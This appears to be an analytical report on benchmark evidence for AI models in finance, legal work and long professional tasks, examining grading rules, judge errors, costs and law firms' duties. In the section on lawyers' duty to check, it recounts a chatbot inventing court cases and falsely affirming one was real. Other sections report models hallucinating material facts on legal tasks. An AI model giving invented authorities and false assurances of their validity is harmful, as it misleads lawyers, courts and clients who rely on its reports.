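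The best overall score had risen to 60.60% by 30 August, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company in the same market. The guide also covers Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades complete research reports on a four-point scale. Professional analysts scored 2.84 and the AI systems 2.31. Another test, BigFinanceBench, marks the derivation and the final answer separately. This would matter for the small company's workbook, because at 10% growth the version with the typed-in tax figure still gives the correct closing cash of 35.5, and a grader who looked only at the answer would give it full marks.

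All these results are older than both Astra models, so they are poor evidence of what either can do. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra on GDP.pdf, which measures reasoning over professional documents in general. GPT-6 Astra, the best model available in September, met every criterion on 31% of attempts, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27%.

The most detailed finance scores for GPT-6 Astra come from Model ML, which tested it on four kinds of financial work besides slides. Astra's closest competitor on price and quality was often Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much cheaper model from Google.

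| Score (cost per task) | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical finance | 93.21 ($6.92) | 92.39 ($0.97) |
| Financial workflows | 72.36 ($1.61) | 76.33 ($0.45) |
| Finding facts in one document | 86.30 ($0.68) | 81.48 (about $0.23) |
| Finding facts across several documents | 78.71 ($2.11) | 63.23 ($0.45) |

GPT-6 Astra's advantage was largest when the facts were spread over several documents, as they usually are in a company valuation. On those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 76.77 for less than half the cost. On calculations, Gemini scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra for about a seventh of the price. Model ML found that GPT-6 Astra set out the components of its calculations more explicitly than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes them easier to check. GPT-6 Astra also found relevant disclosures outside the main financial tables that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

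Model ML's product sends different tasks to different models, so its conclusion that firms should do the same suits its business. But a company mainly interested in promoting OpenAI would be unlikely to have published the result for financial workflows.

None of these finance tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's test, which Hong describes, does, but it uses Epoch's own work instead of a bank's or an accountant's. The new model's lower running costs could change Model ML's comparison. If costs fell to a third on Model ML's tasks, roughly as OpenAI reported for Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $0.54 per financial workflow, close to Gemini's $0.45. An analytical finance task would still cost about $2.31, more than twice Gemini's cost.

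## Legal assignments: Harvey's benchmark

Two outside firms have tested GPT-6.2 Astra on legal work, though none of the finance benchmarks had a result for it. Both firms used tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey, a maker of AI tools for lawyers, published in May 2026. Artificial Analysis runs one of the tests, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which OpenAI cites in its announcement. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on it, with more than double the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2 at about one-sixth of the cost. Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, said the model completed more than three times as many LAB tasks as GPT-6 Astra in Harvey's own evaluations, with 34.5% fewer output tokens.

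Neither statement gives a pass rate, and doubling could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 2% to 4%. OpenAI's claim is based on scores of 7.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which means that Astra fails about six assignments in seven by this test's standard.

### What an assignment contains

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modelled on the way a partner at a large law firm assigns work to an associate, a more junior lawyer. The instructions average fifty words and state what the partner wants, with little detail on how to do it. The agent also receives the client's file, which may hold contracts, emails and firm templates, some of them irrelevant. The agent has to work out which documents matter and produce something a partner could review.

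In one task, a buyer wants to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts have change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights if the company changes hands. A buyer who misses one could pay for a valuable contract and then lose it. The agent has to find these clauses among eight important contracts and other papers, such as an annual report. It must then write the deal team and the board a memo that rates each risk and recommends what to do.

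Harvey planted nine legal issues in the Crestview file and wrote a rubric of 57 pass-or-fail criteria for the memo. An easy criterion requires the memo to note that a licence called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. A harder one requires it to reconcile the contracts' different definitions of "change of control".

The first release of LAB had 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, including mergers, capital markets, tax, litigation and bankruptcy. The tasks have more than 75,000 criteria in total, or about 60 each. Harvey started from real client matters and split them into jobs that an associate would get, but it also used software to generate documents and scenarios. Generated files may be tidier than a real client's. Harvey says the 24 areas don't cover everything a large firm does. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) notes that the code and part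 of the dataset are public.

### Who grades the work

Language models grade the work. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a page about another leaderboard for the benchmark, the judge model checks the agent's files against one criterion at a time. A task scores 100% if every criterion passes and zero otherwise, which Harvey calls all-pass grading.

Grupen and colleagues defend the all-pass rule with the example of a report that finds eight of ten risks. They argue that it isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or be discovered only after closing. This is a good argument for criteria about legal issues, but the rubrics also cover things like formatting. A memo whose only fault is a badly formatted table scores zero, the same as one that misses a serious risk, even though a partner can fix the table in a minute.

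Scores depend heavily on the test. Harvey (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, the company's older test of shorter legal questions, but 2.5% on LAB.

For LAB-AA, Harvey supplies 120 private tasks, five for each area of law, and Artificial Analysis runs the models. A single task can move an area's score by 20 percentage points, so scores for individual areas, such as tax or bankruptcy, are not very reliable. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes the first version, from July, in which one Google model did all the grading.

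Version 1.1 has three judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If two of them pass a memo on every criterion and one doesn't, the memo gets two-thirds of a pass. Artificial Analysis found that the judges showed little preference for their own work.

The new version also checks each document against its sources for hallucinations, which are statements that the model made up. Any hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance reduces the task's score to zero, even if the document meets the whole rubric. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so Claude Fable 5's leading score of 14.2% on the July version doesn't mean that the newer Fable 5.2, which scored 7.2% on the new version, is worse at legal work.

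### The launch claims in absolute numbers

These figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

| System (effort setting) | Pass rate | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (maximum) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (high) | 13.3% | 92.5% | 0.03 | $3.86 |
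| Muse Wonder Full (maximum) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 | $2.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium) | 6.4% | 89.3% | 0.56 | $9.67 |

OpenAI's comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 is accurate. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate is 2.1 times as high as Fable's, at 16% of the cost. Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model from October, came closer, trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by only 1.9 points, or about two tasks out of 120. In a test of this size, chance could easily move a score of 15% by three points, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Meta's model may not be real, though its lead over Fable is much less likely to be due to chance.

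The cost advantage depends on the effort settings. At medium effort, Fable's pass rate drops by 0.8 points and its cost falls to about a quarter. GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort still has twice that pass rate at 40% of the cost, so it remains the better buy on this test, though its cost advantage is smaller than the one-sixth figure suggests.

Harvey's claim of a threefold improvement over GPT-6 Astra is harder to confirm. Artificial Analysis' figures show a 1.7-fold improvement. When the older model completes so few tasks, one or two more can change the ratio a lot. For example, if GPT-6 Astra had completed 5 of 120 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 16, the ratio would be 3.2, but if the older model had completed 7, it would be 2.3. Harvey may also have used different tools, judges or settings. Its statement is good evidence that the new model is better at LAB, but weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

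The token saving fits well with outside figures. Using 34.5% fewer output tokens at a 20% lower price per token cuts the cost of output by about 48%, and Artificial Analysis found that total cost per task fell by 54%.

### Why small gains can double a pass rate

Suppose a memo has to meet 40 criteria to pass, and the model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. If that chance is 97%, the memo passes 0.97⁴⁰ of the time, or about 30%. At 99%, it passes about 67% of the time. An increase of two percentage points per criterion more than doubles the pass rate, and the effect is larger for longer rubrics.

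| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pass rate with 40 criteria | Pass rate with 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 5% |
| 97% | 30% | 16% |
| 98% | 45% | 30% |
| 99% | 67% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 94% |

A model can therefore score a high average and still make a mistake in most documents. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria on LAB-AA, which works out to an average of about four missed criteria in a task with 60.

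Real errors aren't independent, though. With 60 independent criteria, a 93.8% chance of meeting each one would produce a pass rate of 2%, far below the actual 15.0%. Mistakes cluster because several criteria often cover the same issue. In the Crestview task, each legal issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommendation. An agent that overlooks one clause can fail all of them and still get everything else right. Clustering also weakens the doubling effect. GPT-6 Astra met 90.6% of the criteria, and if errors were independent, the rise to 93.8% would have multiplied its pass rate by about eight.

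The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the judges. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of correct criteria, a flawless memo with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time, and averaging three such judges wouldn't help. Faults in the test matter just as much, because one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private tasks and replaced a source document that didn't match. The judges also couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't properly grade marked-up contracts until Vals AI found and fixed the problem.

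Although 15.0% of the memos pass, many of the others may need only one or two corrections, and Artificial Analysis publishes separate near-pass rates for them. But a partner reviewing real memos has no rubric for finding missing points or identifying the clean memos, so every memo still needs a full review. It's also unclear how well human lawyers would do, because neither Harvey's launch post nor its first set of results includes a score for them. They might also miss something in a list of 60 criteria.

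The first results suggest a way to get better work from an agent. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) compared how agents went about their tasks. Agents that checked and revised a draft scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best model scored only 7.1%. Those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. The comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the improvement, since better models may check more often, but asking for a check against the source documents before delivery takes a firm little effort.

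### A different leaderboard

Two days after the launch, Vals AI published results from its own run of Harvey's private tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.25% and came twelfth out of 44 models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.08%.

Vals AI warns that its scores aren't comparable with LAB-AA's. It used two older judge models and Harvey's software, which includes ready-made tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. When LAB-AA launched, Artificial Analysis gave models only a simple tool for running code. Vals AI also graded on the criteria alone, without a hallucination check, which may explain much of the difference in ranking.

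| Model | LAB-AA v1.1 | Vals AI | Material hallucinations per task on LAB-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 16.25% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 7.08% | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 23.33% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 21.25% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 18.33% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 5.00% | 0.75 |

OpenAI's models rarely invent anything on these tasks, and their scores are similar on both tests. Muse Wonder Full, Qwen4 Max and Grok 4.7 invent far more, and score about twice as high when nobody checks for inventions. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, so the tools and judges must matter too. No Gemini model is among the top fifteen entries on LAB-AA, so Gemini 4 Argon either scored below 6.4% there or wasn't tested.

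OpenAI's record therefore holds for LAB-AA but not for every test that uses Harvey's tasks. LAB-AA's rule is probably more useful to a law firm, since a memo that describes a clause the contract doesn't contain can do more harm than one that omits a severity rating. A firm that already checks every statement against its source has less reason to rule out the models at the top of Vals AI's list.

Vals AI's results support part of OpenAI's claim about Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks as Fable, but it cost 38% as much, not the one-sixth OpenAI claimed. It also completed 2.3 times as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra. That ratio is below Harvey's figure, but closer to it than Artificial Analysis' result is.

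### Astra for Law and the brief-writing test

Astra for Law has the highest score on LAB-AA, 20.8%, which is equivalent to 25 completed tasks out of 120, compared with 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra alone. Astra for Law combines an Astra model with a legal search index, instructions and settings for legal work. OpenAI released an updated version of it on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers could easily confuse the two results.

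OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) invites ChatGPT Enterprise customers to request access to the updated version. For a firm that selects the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra, the relevant pass rate is 15.0%, which the model reaches only at the maximum effort setting. At medium effort it passes 8.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than GPT-6 Astra does at maximum.

OpenAI also reports a result for Astra for Law on LAB: USCL, a test of brief writing that Harvey developed with Grubel. A brief is a lawyer's written argument to a court. It has to persuade a judge, and opposing lawyers will look for weaknesses in it, whereas the Crestview memo only has to inform the client's own team. OpenAI calls the updated Astra for Law "a top performer" on LAB: USCL but claims first place on LAB-AA, so another system may have matched or beaten it at writing briefs. The result OpenAI reports gives little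 indication of how many of the system's briefs a lawyer could file without major changes, and it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra without the legal configuration.

### Harvey as author and customer

Harvey has several reasons to want OpenAI's models to look good. It sells products that use them, and OpenAI's start-up fund led its first funding round in 2022. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey among the customers that will be able to build on the system, so Harvey could sell a product based on the system that leads its own benchmark. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Grupen told OpenAI that it approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". Later in September, Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, another of LAB's creators, praised the model in OpenAI's customer story *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

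Its published results don't show any obvious favouritism. In May, Grupen and colleagues ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first with 7.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. Harvey published GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 2.5% in a post announcing that its customers could use that model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contributed to LAB, and because the code is public, outsiders can find faults, as Vals AI did.

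Artificial Analysis provides some independence, since it runs the models and writes its own prompts. But Harvey writes the tasks and criteria, and it helped design version 1.1. The hallucination check they added together suits OpenAI's models particularly well. Harvey had a good reason to add it, because its studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred. A law firm would want such a check whichever developer benefited.

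Training on the public tasks is harder to rule out. Grupen and colleagues suggest that developers use the rubric criteria as training rewards, and report that researchers were already using LAB to improve models. Because the 120 test tasks are private, a model can't memorise their answers. But it could still learn what Harvey's rubrics tend to reward, such as a severity rating for every risk, which a partner at a firm with different habits might value less.

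## Legal research with Astra for Law

In Harvey's assignments, the client's file holds most of what the agent needs, but legal research involves solving a client's problem using statutes and court decisions outside the file. OpenAI launched Astra for Law, for research and drafting, on 17 September 2026, two months before GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From a client's problem to a supported answer

A sample question in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on US law, concerns a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. The haulier chose two trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the haulier for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. Both compressors failed four months after delivery. Two months later the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the bankruptcy trustee refused to honour the warranty. The haulier has stopped paying, with about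 $238,000 of payments remaining, although the lease calls them "absolute and unconditional". The agent must determine whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

A researcher first has to turn these facts into a legal question. The client wants to know whether it must pay for trailers that don't work, which depends on whether the contract is a "finance lease" under Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that Virginia has enacted. In a finance lease, the lessor doesn't choose or supply the goods but buys them for the lease, and the customer gets one of four kinds of notice about the purchase. The haulier received the full purchase agreement before it signed, which meets the notice requirement. A model that misses this detail may treat the contract as an ordinary lease and research the wrong rules.

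The next job is to find the authorities, meaning the statutes, regulations and court decisions that bear on the question. The results depend heavily on the search terms. Lawyers call a promise to pay no matter what happens a "hell or high water" clause, and a search for "broken trailer" may miss the cases about it. A model may also stop searching as soon as it has enough for a plausible answer, or fill a gap from memory. Language models write by predicting likely text, and case citations follow a regular pattern of two names, a volume, a series of reports and a page, so a model can easily produce a citation for a case that never existed.

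The researcher then has to find the right passage. In the Virginia code, section 8.2A-407 makes the customer's promises "irrevocable and independent" once the customer accepts the goods. A court's opinion is harder to use than a statute because it may run to dozens of pages, usually describes the losing side's arguments, and may include a dissent. A model can quote a real case word for word and still get the law wrong if the words come from the dissent.

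Even a passage that is on point may come from a decision that doesn't bind the court. Virginia's trial courts must follow the Supreme Court of Virginia, but they can ignore a decision from Ohio. This is especially easy to overlook with Article 2A, because nearly every state has enacted it in similar words, so an Ohio case can seem to apply directly.

The authority must also still be good law. A later court may have overruled the case, or the legislature may have amended the statute after the parties signed the lease. An opinion's text doesn't change when a court overrules it, so a model can't detect this from the opinion alone. Lawyers check with citators, services such as Shepard's and KeyCite that list later decisions and flag the damaging ones.

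Finally, the researcher writes an answer with a supporting source for each statement of law. Vals AI publishes one AI agent's full answer, which is "no" to both questions: the haulier has to keep paying, and it bears the loss from the manufacturer's bankruptcy. The answer also explains why the haulier had accepted the trailers. A weaker answer might leave this out, even though the rule applies only after acceptance.

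Across all the models that Vals AI tested, many of them small and cheap, 28.4% of answers passed. The rate fell to 20.7% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of different states, and every model did worse on these than on the rest. By contrast, questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average, with a pass rate of 27.3%.

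### What OpenAI added to GPT-6 Astra

Astra for Law launched as GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, reports that the index reaches more than 230 million URLs and that OpenAI adds sources daily. It covers US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and government agency decisions. The case law comes from CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. A URL could lead to a whole opinion or to one section of a regulation, so the total is a poor measure of how complete the index is.

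Taylor (2026) reports in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* that OpenAI designed the system to analyse a client's facts, develop arguments and identify strong counterarguments. The index should help most with finding authorities and passages, while the instructions should help most with framing the question and anticipating the other side. Checking that a case is still good law remains difficult because the model has to connect a new ruling with the older one it overturns, even when daily updates have added the new ruling to the index.

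Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg once told OpenAI that retrieval alone could answer only very simple questions, because a lawyer researching case law is "finding ammo for your argument". Harvey and OpenAI therefore trained a custom model with more legal knowledge. Astra for Law instead uses a stronger general model to reason and search to supply the law. This makes it easier to keep current, since OpenAI can add a new decision to an index overnight without more training.

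At launch, only selected US firms could use the system, through a programme called Trusted Access in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI also planned an API version for legal AI companies such as Harvey and Legora, but gave no date or price. Since November, any ChatGPT Enterprise customer has been able to request access.

A public index doesn't hold a firm's own memos, contracts and negotiating positions. Riley reports that Astra for Law launched with 26 plugins from partner companies. They connect ChatGPT to programs such as Relativity, which lawyers use to search evidence, and iManage, which stores firms' documents. OpenAI's engineers have also built tools inside individual firms. Sullivan & Cromwell's tool uses the firm's playbooks and selected earlier deals to analyse a new agreement, then proposes changes to the wording. Ropes & Gray's tool is for checking companies before a deal.

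Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, told Riley that lawyers need "trusted intelligence" and proper governance as well as links between programs. His company owns Westlaw, one of the main commercial legal databases, so he has a commercial reason to say this. But Westlaw also has editors' summaries and the KeyCite citator, which a collection of court opinions alone doesn't include.

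### The September test

OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 questions from the private part of Vals AI's benchmark. It passed 54.0% of them, while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search passed 38.7%. Both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort.

Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the benchmark's questions, model answers and rubrics. Rubrics average about nine items and have at most 31, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. This all-or-nothing rule is easier to defend here than in Harvey's benchmark, because Vals AI's experts list only what a correct answer must contain. Vals AI argues that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it seems sound but omits a critical point.

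The gap of 15.3 percentage points is equivalent to about 31 questions out of 200. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than ten points in a test of this size. (A share of 38.7% would be 77.4 questions, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs, which makes the result a little more reliable.)

Both systems use the same underlying model, so the improvement must come from what OpenAI added. It's less clear how much comes from the index, because Astra for Law also has legal instructions and settings. To distinguish their effects, OpenAI would have to test the index and the instructions separately.

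Two other results suggest that the index matters. Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on questions that depended on case law. On another set of questions, which OpenAI describes as audited, it was up to 54% better at finding the right passage within an opinion, a figure unrelated to the pass rate. Both figures are relative increases given without a baseline. A 24% increase could mean finding 62 of 100 cases instead of 50, or 31 instead of 25.

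Vals AI gives every agent a tool for searching case law as well as web search. In its own run, GPT-6 Astra still passed only 39.4% of the questions, about the same as with web search alone in OpenAI's run. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, having a case-law search tool added very little. OpenAI's index may be much better than Vals AI's tool, or the instructions may have contributed more to OpenAI's results than the launch figures suggest.

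Astra for Law still failed 46% of the questions, or about 92 of the 200. Many of these answers were probably close, as Vals AI confirms that models often miss only one or two required elements. With ten independent rubric items per question, a system that got each item right 94% of the time would pass only 54% of questions. But as with Harvey's memos, a lawyer can't tell which answers are complete, so they all need checking.

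Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, which reproduces a post by Harvey, describes a set of US case-law problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. Harvey and its partner Snorkel AI chose the problems because models failed them, so the set shows that such problems exist but not how common they are.

Human researchers make mistakes too. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) describes an earlier study in which AI products equalled or exceeded the accuracy of human lawyers. The study used 200 US research questions and compared the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage with ChatGPT. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that it included none of the market leaders. Its human score can't be compared with Astra for Law's 54.0% because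 the tests were different, but the study is a good reason not to assume that an associate would get 100%.

### Rivals and the November update

Vals AI's leaderboard of 5 November covers 91 models but not Astra for Law, and it is older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Questions passed | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
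| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | $21.61 | 77 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |

The top four models are practically tied. All the scores are consistent with a test of 208 questions, which would put Gemini 4 Carbon just one question ahead of the next three models.

GPT-6 Astra came 36th, well behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It used about a fifth as many tokens, so it may have stopped researching too early. OpenAI advertises lower token use as an advantage of its newer models, but in legal research a short search can miss the deciding case.

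Astra for Law's score of 54.0% in September would put it close to the leaders, but the comparison is unfair to them because OpenAI tested its model with its own legal index, while the leaderboard models all used Vals AI's tools. Gemini or Claude might also improve with a better index. A law firm choosing between complete products would need all of them tested on the same questions, each with its own search tools.

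The cost differences are large in relative terms, but even $23 is much less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. A cheaper answer therefore costs more overall if a lawyer has to spend an extra hour correcting it.

Pass rates also differ widely by area of law. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the questions on health law and 18% of those on family law. There were only 22 family law questions, so that score is imprecise, but models in general did worst on them, with an average pass rate of 15.9%. Family law varies from state to state, which may be part of the reason. These systems will probably perform much worse for a firm that handles divorces than the overall scores suggest.

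OpenAI calls the version of Astra for Law released on 17 November a "top performer" on the Legal Research Bench. It uses the same phrase for the brief-writing test, and on both tests a rival may have done as well or better. The 54.0% score is for the September version, and the new model could have raised or lowered it. A firm also can't use that score to predict how well GPT-6.2 Astra would do alone. The September model passed about two questions in five without the legal additions and more than half with them, and a lawyer who selects the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work doesn't get those additions.

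### A lawyer's duty to check

A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for its contents, even if another person or an AI wrote it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims.

The best-known case about invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over an injury from a metal serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited six decisions that didn't exist. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it said yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He saw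 nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers made matters much worse by standing by the cases after the court and the other side had questioned them.

ChatGPT at that time generated answers from its training data without looking cases up. A system that searches an index and opens the documents should produce far fewer fake cases, and a lawyer can follow a link to see that a decision exists. The lawyer still has to read the passage, confirm that it supports the sentence in the brief, check whether it binds the court and run the case through a citator. Asking the same model whether its citations are correct doesn't replace these checks. The lawyers in Mata relied on such an answer, and it was wrong.

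The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules form the basis of most states' rules for lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. How much checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might skim a summary made for internal use but must verify the authorities in a brief. The opinion also applies the duty to supervise, so a partner who lets associates use AI must set clear policies and make sure they are trained.

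### Keeping a client's confidences

Lawyers must also protect their clients' information, and the facts needed to answer a research question are often confidential. The haulier might not want its lender to learn that it's planning to stop paying. Opinion 512 says that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter such information into a tool that learns from what its users type, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

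OpenAI offers eligible firms zero data retention on the API, so it doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, it excludes firms' use from human review by default. These controls limit what OpenAI can keep or see, but a firm also has to control what its agents send elsewhere, for example when a model puts a client's name into a web search or passes a document to another company's plugin.

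Large law firms, like banks, have information barriers, which lawyers call "ethical walls". An agent that searches all of a firm's documents could breach one just by answering a question. Riley reports that the law firm Latham & Watkins is working with OpenAI on how the system should handle these walls, permissions and clients' own instructions. Until that work is finished, a firm would be wise to give the agent only the files that the lawyer using it may see.

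### Accounts from firms and their suppliers

Much of the public praise for Astra in legal work comes from companies that sell software to lawyers. In OpenAI's September customer story, Harvey reported substantial improvements in formatting and awareness of context with GPT-6 Astra. Lawyers can store preferences in Harvey's product, such as using numbered lists, marking urgent issues in colour, or favouring EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings. The model uses these preferences alongside the source material when drafting. This helps lawyers who would otherwise reformat every memo, but it doesn't show whether the legal analysis improved.

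Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the views of two such companies and adds that legal AI has limited use by itself until it reaches a hard-to-define level of dependability, after which it becomes immensely powerful. The September test shows why that threshold is hard to reach in research. If a lawyer has to repeat the whole search to find out whether an answer is complete, a system that is right 54% of the time saves less work than one would expect from that figure. It can still save time if it quickly finds good authorities for the lawyer to start from.

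Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray and Latham & Watkins have large technology budgets, libraries of past deals and, in some cases, help from OpenAI's engineers, so a lawyer in a two-person practice won't necessarily get the same results from the same model.

### Outside the United States

Taylor, who writes for an Australian legal magazine, reported that Astra for Law was available only in the United States at launch, with more countries expected soon. Its index covers only US law, so wider access wouldn't by itself make it suitable for Australian or English research. For other countries' law, the model has to rely on web search, its training or sources the firm connects.

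The haulier's case shows how badly this could go wrong. In Virginia, the finance company gives no implied promise that the trailers are of decent quality. In England, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies a term about quality into a business's contract to hire out goods, and this applies to the finance company as the owner. Finance companies usually exclude the term, but the exclusion has to be reasonable. If an English lawyer received the Virginia answer with the place names changed, the memo would be clear and well argued but wouldn't address whether the exclusion was reasonable.

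## Long professional and scientific tasks

Harvey's benchmark covers only law. OpenAI cites a broader benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), for its broadest claim about professional work. It covers 55 fields, from machining to video editing. To choose them, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, started with the US government's list of occupations, dropped those whose core work doesn't happen on a computer, and grouped the rest by the kind of software work they involve.

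### What a task in Agents' Last Exam involves

Each task comes from a project that a professional has already completed, often over days or weeks. The professional supplies a description, the input files, the name of the software, the expected result and a way to mark the work. Reviewers reject tasks that are too small, such as applying a colour filter to a video. Moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race qualifies because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out of every frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

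The agent works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the necessary programs installed. It reads the client's files from one folder and saves its work in another. A third folder, which the agent can't see, holds the reference answer.

A program marks most of the work, and a language model judges a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video. One group of tasks involves G-code, the instructions that steer a computer-controlled cutting machine, for 18 different workpieces. Under the most common marking scheme, work must meet a condition to earn any credit. For a cutting path, the condition could be that the tool never collides with anything. A path that meets it then gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the finished part matches the reference.

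Sun and colleagues report both pass rates and average scores. In June 2026 the best system was Codex running GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% of all tasks. On the easiest 67 tasks it passed 38.1% and had an average score of 64.7%. On the hardest 38 it passed none and had an average score of 11.2%.

In about three-quarters of its failed tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the job or chosen the wrong approach. The agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have opened specialist software, apparently because they didn't know the field well enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several models since then, so these results are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong.

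A newer test suggests that long professional tasks were still hard for AI models in the autumn. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 130 healthcare and finance tasks. The average healthcare task would take a professional about 14 hours, and the average finance task about 17. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but met every criterion in only about a quarter of its attempts. Some agents accepted a statement in the request that the files contradicted, or carried one wrong input through an otherwise consistent analysis. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers agreed with each other would miss both errors. The results were published in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

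### How large is the lead?

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. By these figures, OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, was already roughly level with Anthropic's current model on this test, leading it by only 0.3 points.

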